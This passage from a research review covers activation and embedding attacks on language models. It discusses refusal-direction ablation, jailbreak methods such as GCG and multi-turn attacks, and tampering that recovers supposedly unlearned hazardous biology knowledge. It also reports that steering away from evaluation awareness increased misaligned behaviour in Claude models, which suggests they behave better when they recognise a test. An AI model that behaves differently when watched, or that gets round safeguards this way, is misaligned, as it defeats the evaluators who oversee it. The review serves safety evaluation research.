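Removing the refusal direction best imitates jailbreaks that start with a request the model would normally refuse and then suppress the refusal. Yu and colleagues found evidence for this in single-message attacks that use optimised suffixes, automated rewrites or fixed templates. Training the model with the direction removed also made suffixes and rewrites much less successful, as we would expect if these attacks exploit the same weakness as removing the direction.

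Attacks that make the request look different to the model are harder to imitate this way. Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT-trained Llama, often by getting it to answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, so using more varied instructions might help. CodeChameleon, which uses encryption and code, is a clearer case, since ReFAT barely protected Qwen against it in Chen and colleagues' tests. Prompts containing many examples of compliance may be another exception, since they increased compliance in Mishra and colleagues' experiments without bringing the model's overall state closer to a steered one.

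The perturbation could also fail to model attacks that use long conversations, for a different reason. Some of Li and colleagues' testers sent a series of messages that each looked harmless but together made a harmful request. If no single message strongly activates the refusal direction, the attacker has nothing to suppress, and training a model to refuse without that direction may not help. Alternatively, the direction may be active at first and weaken as the conversation goes on, in which case ReFAT might offer some protection. Li and colleagues published the prompts from 537 successful conversations, so researchers could compare the two explanations by replaying those conversations and measuring how active the refusal direction is after each message.

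## Does the success of an activation attack predict the success of an input attack?

Activation attacks can help predict which models in a group are most vulnerable to adversarial prompts, but they don't establish a limit on how vulnerable any single model is. Their raw success rates are also hard to interpret, because an attacker who sets activations controls far more numbers than one who writes a prompt.

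### How much more control activations give

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this advantage by asking how much text an attacker can dictate. He cut eight small language models just after the embedding table and let the attacker add vectors of any size to the activations of the first $a$ tokens. The target was a string of random tokens, and gradient descent had 300 steps to find a perturbation that made the model output it. Let $t_{\max}$ be the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Fort found that

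$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the activation dimensions that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of different contexts and targets that a single perturbation has to handle at once. The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can dictate.

| Model | Activation dimensions $d$ | $\kappa$ | $d/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
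| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |

In the two largest models, changing one token's activations can control more than 100 output tokens. The attack weakens only slowly as the distance between the attacked token and the target grows. On Pythia-70M, the multiplier stayed the same with up to 100 random tokens between them and was still about 8 with 2,000.

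Fort then attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. His search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best one, and moved on to the next position. It needed about 12 replaced tokens to force one chosen output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. On average that is about 8 input tokens per output token, or a multiplier of 0.12. A token's activations therefore give about 200 times as much control as the token itself.

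Fort explains the difference by counting bits. A token's activations in this model are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,304 tokens is worth only 15.6 bits. If control over the output were proportional to the number of bits the attacker sets, activations would be about 520 times as powerful as tokens. Given how simple the theory is, Fort considers the measured factor of 200 a good match. He also calculates how many input bits the attacker needs to determine one output bit:

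$$\chi=\frac{d\,p}{\kappa\,\log_2 V},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per activation and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The result is 21.7 for activations and 8.3 for tokens, so tokens are more effective bit for bit. Fort suggests that this is because the model learned to read tokens, not arbitrary vectors. It could also be that the model doesn't use all 16 bits. If only about 6 of them mattered, the two values would be equal.

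The theory also predicts that $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $d$, but the evidence is mixed. Across the eight models, $d/\kappa$ varies by more than a factor of three. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same $d$, yet $\kappa$ is nearly twice as large for one as for the other.

The factor of 200 probably overstates how much easier it is to jailbreak a model through its activations. An attacker who chooses $a$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}304$ has $V^a$ options and can therefore produce at most that many different continuations. If the target is a random string one token longer than the attack, at most one target in 50,304 is reachable. A large gap between token and activation attacks is therefore unavoidable with random targets. A harmful reply should be easier to reach with tokens, because the model already assigns it a far higher probability than a random string and the attacker can accept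 many different wordings.

Some systems accept vectors from outside, and Fort points to models that insert encoded images or retrieved documents among the token embeddings. But an attacker who controls only the image is limited to the vectors that the image encoder can produce.

### Attacks that break every model

An attack that always succeeds can't be used to compare models. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added freely chosen embeddings to harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any reply during the search contained no common refusal phrase. When they optimised the embeddings separately for each request, the attack broke every request on Llama-2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, and at least 99.4% on Vicuna. This criterion is easy to meet. In one case, counting all the replies instead of a single one raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

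According to figures cited by Schwinn and colleagues, GCG, which searches for text suffixes, succeeded on 56.0% of requests for Llama-2 and 99.0% for Vicuna. Llama-2 therefore resists these suffixes much better than Vicuna, but an embedding attack of unlimited size does not reveal this difference. Embedding perturbations of unlimited size also broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues had trained to resist small ones. Limiting the perturbation's size can reveal differences between models, but their ranking may then depend on the limit chosen.

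Schwinn and colleagues also used embedding attacks to test whether supposedly deleted information remained in a model. The attacks extracted considerably more of it than direct questions did.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested directly whether the success of activation attacks predicts the success of input attacks, using 65 models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous biology. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and saving eight versions of the model during each training run, and they added one published model. They measured each attack by how much it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

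Five attacks changed only the input. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose tokens, BEAST builds a suffix from tokens that the model finds likely, and a modified PAIR has another language model write the suffix. The fifth was a handwritten prompt that presented the questions as part of an answer key. The other six attacks tampered with the model:

- a perturbation to the embeddings
- a perturbation to the activations at layer 5
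- pruning, which removed the 15% of weights that matter least
- "benign" fine-tuning, or a little further training, on encyclopaedia text
- fine-tuning of all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning of small added matrices (LoRA) on biology papers

Che and colleagues designed each attack to work on any question, so that a higher score would mean recovered knowledge rather than a forced answer. The table shows the accuracy of the most successful version from each unlearning run, before any attack and after the best attack of each kind.

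| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
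| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Pullback and project | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tampering shows that most of the knowledge was still there after representation rerouting, although input attacks alone suggest it had been removed. Fine-tuning was especially effective. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, but its models often had trouble writing fluently. Latent adversarial training did not help here, since the RMU model trained with it scored higher than plain RMU in every column.

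Across the 65 models, embedding attacks, layer-5 attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to succeed more on models that were more vulnerable to input attacks. They predicted the success of an input attack less well than did other input attacks, whose correlations with each other ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Che and colleagues found that three principal components explain 89% of the variation in attack success, and suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The two activation attacks took less computation than the gradient-guided searches. Each used 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG used 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes.

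By contrast, the more successful of full and LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. An evaluator could therefore use the better fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what input attacks might achieve. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this doesn't show that activation perturbations give cautious estimates.

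### Predicting an attack that others cannot see

In a stricter test, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a private input attack whose details the rest of the team could not see. All the correlations were weaker than before. Che and colleagues report that pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated clearly with this attack, but they do not say the same of the embedding or layer-5 attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

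Che and colleagues also checked whether the attacks predicted scores on a different test of biological knowledge, written by AISI. After accounting for how well WMDP-Bio accuracy alone predicted those scores, they again found only weak correlations, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

They then asked whether tampering attacks add anything for an evaluator who already has some input attacks. They used linear regressions to predict the highest success rate of any input attack on a model from the success rates of a few other attacks. To simulate evaluating an unfamiliar model, they tested each regression on models from an unlearning method excluded from its fitting data. With four attacks as predictors, the best regression reached a correlation of 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks were allowed. Each of the five best combinations of three attacks included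 a tampering attack. Two of the five used the embedding attack, and none used the layer-5 attack.

Part of this gain may come from the search method. The second search included every combination from the first and many more, so its best result could not be worse and could be better by chance. Che and colleagues argue that the true gain is probably larger, because the two most effective input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are so similar that each predicts the other well. Existing input attacks may not predict a new one as well. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks.

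In a second experiment, Che and colleagues tested jailbreaks on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with latent adversarial training. With so few models, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of ordinary input attacks. The success of tampering attacks did correlate with that of Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several messages. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the five ordinary input attacks on eight of the nine models, but it did not usually exceed Cascade. An estimate of attack success based on fine-tuning may therefore be cautious for single-message attacks but too low for attacks that use several messages.

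### Why a correlation is not a bound

An activation attack can rank models correctly by their vulnerability to input attacks and still underestimate how often those attacks succeed. Suppose an activation attack succeeds on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests for three models, and the best prompts succeed on 50%, 60% and 70%. The two rates are perfectly correlated, but the activation attack's rate is 40 points lower for each model. A regression could correct for this, but only if someone has already measured how often the best prompts succeed on similar models.

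Predictions for individual models can be far off even when the correlation is high. With a correlation $r$, the typical error of a linear prediction is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the scores. If the models' worst-case scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error is 6.4 points at $r=0.77$ and 5.6 points at $r=0.83$, and the errors for some models will be much larger.

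Che and colleagues' 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would, because all come from Llama-3-8B and most were saved during the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues warn that the data points are not independent and use their p-values only as a rough guide. The same limitation applies to the result that fine-tuning was at least as effective as any of five known attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Adding a single new attack also raised the number of exceptions from one to five.

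The relation can also change once developers train against the attack they use for testing, and a model can fall far from the trend in either direction. The LAT-trained Llama resisted an attack on its reply but not steering. People using only text broke CYGNET far more often than an embedding attack did.

However well an attack ranks other models, an upper bound for one model still requires a covering set and a proof.

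### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Attack success is also a poor guide to how often a failure would occur in normal use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared input methods and activation methods on this question. Given a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs, they wanted the probability that a model $M$ picks a particular token $t$ as its next token:

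$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,[M(x)=t].$$

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings and random Spanish tokens. They chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually find no input that produced the chosen token.

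The input methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce $t$, then weight each success to correct for the search. If the search draws an input with probability $q(x)$ and the original distribution draws it with probability $p(x)$, a success on that input counts as $p(x)/q(x)$, so a success on an input that the search makes a million times more likely counts as one millionth. One version adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other changes one token at a time, using a procedure adapted from GCG, and can find tokens that matter only in combination.

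The main activation method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find any input that produces $t$. It records the final activation for each of $n$ random inputs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ lies along a direction that favours $t$. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\ \text{makes the model output } t\}.$$

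QLD pairs the first part of every recorded activation with the second part of every other, so 65,536 recorded activations give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose the model outputs $t$ exactly when both parts are unusually high, and each part is that high for one input in 10,000. QLD then estimates a probability of one in 100 million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two parts are never high together, to one in 10,000, if they are always high on the same inputs.

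Like an activation attack, QLD can use activations that no input produces. But it weights them by how often their parts occur, much as Hubinger's formula weights each pseudo-input by its probability.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than QLD in Wu and Hilton's tests. QLD did better than a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the gap between $t$'s logit and the highest logit. That simpler method was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The version of importance sampling that adjusts tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, and the GCG-based version worked best on the larger ones.

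Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation methods because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when it is infeasible to find an input that produces it. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability. Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. Doing this with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, but doing it with QLD would be a new method.

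In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question the ranking. In the rarest cases, the input methods often find no example and estimate the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator studying an unknown failure doesn't have these true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu used an error measure that stays finite at zero, so they didn't need the adjustment.

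They also developed an activation method that estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It starts with typical activations and scores each one by how close $t$ is to having the highest logit. Each stage keeps the highest-scoring activations, copies them, and randomly perturbs the copies while keeping them plausible under a fitted distribution. The final estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. For example, eight stages that each keep a tenth of the activations give a probability of one in 100 million.

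When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. That may suit an evaluator who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a catastrophic failure. The staged method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, especially for hexadecimal strings, because real activations did not follow the fitted distribution.

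Both papers study single tokens in very small models, which is very different from studying harmful replies by a chatbot. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and others (2026) that is closer to the chatbot case. It steers a model towards harmful replies to a fixed request, then weights each reply by how likely the unsteered model was to produce it. The activation perturbation makes harmful replies easy to find, and the weights correct for its effect on how often they occur. This gives the risk for that request, but not for the worst possible request.

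### Steering in place of a realistic test

Evaluators also use activation perturbations when they cannot write the input they need. To learn how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, they need a test that the model does not recognise as one, and such tests are increasingly difficult to make. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more often than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5 is sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

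Developers can instead suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers such experiments with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and with longer simulated conversations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic took some of the steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features and others from pairs of contrasting statements, such as ones that call a scenario fictional or real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that steering greatly reduced the model's remarks about tests and, in some cases, increased misaligned behaviour. The rate of misalignment reportedly rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

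Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, mostly with modest effects:

| Model | Behaviour that got worse under steering | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts | Most other tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts | Deception, power-seeking, self-preservation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deception and important omissions, slightly more than in earlier models | Effect still modest overall |

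The first row comes from Anthropic's report, as quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*. The second comes from Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes, *Evaluation Awareness*. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also check real requests, and steering would remove a safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same internal representation on records of real misuse attempts. If it is active there too, the steered model is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use.

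The interpretation also depends on whether the vector changes only the model's awareness of the test, which *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives reason to doubt. In that study, steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy (the tendency to please the user) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming, so directions with quite different labels can have similar effects.

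An evaluator can check for side effects by steering in the opposite direction, or with random vectors of the same length. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried suppressing and increasing evaluation awareness in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Without steering, the model's self-preservation score was 33.2%. Steering in either direction lowered it, to 22.4% and 27.0%. The average of these two scores is 8.5 points below the unsteered score, and each differs from the average by only 2.3 points. Most of the drop therefore came from steering itself rather than its direction, although the scores also varied a lot between runs.

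Steering could even become a new sign that a model can use to tell that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors, with no false alarms, and named the concept behind 71.2% of them. The models became easier to steer on the benchmarks tested, even though they could detect the vectors. Because they were trained for this task, the result does not show that ordinary models can detect steering.

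A prompt may work better than a steering vector when the missing information can be put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a particular marker more often when its prompt looks like an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero, while steering vectors had less effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering gave only partial control in six open-weight models, even though evaluation awareness was easy to read from their activations. So if steering changes a model's behaviour only slightly, awareness of the test may barely affect that behaviour, or the steering may have left much of the awareness in place.
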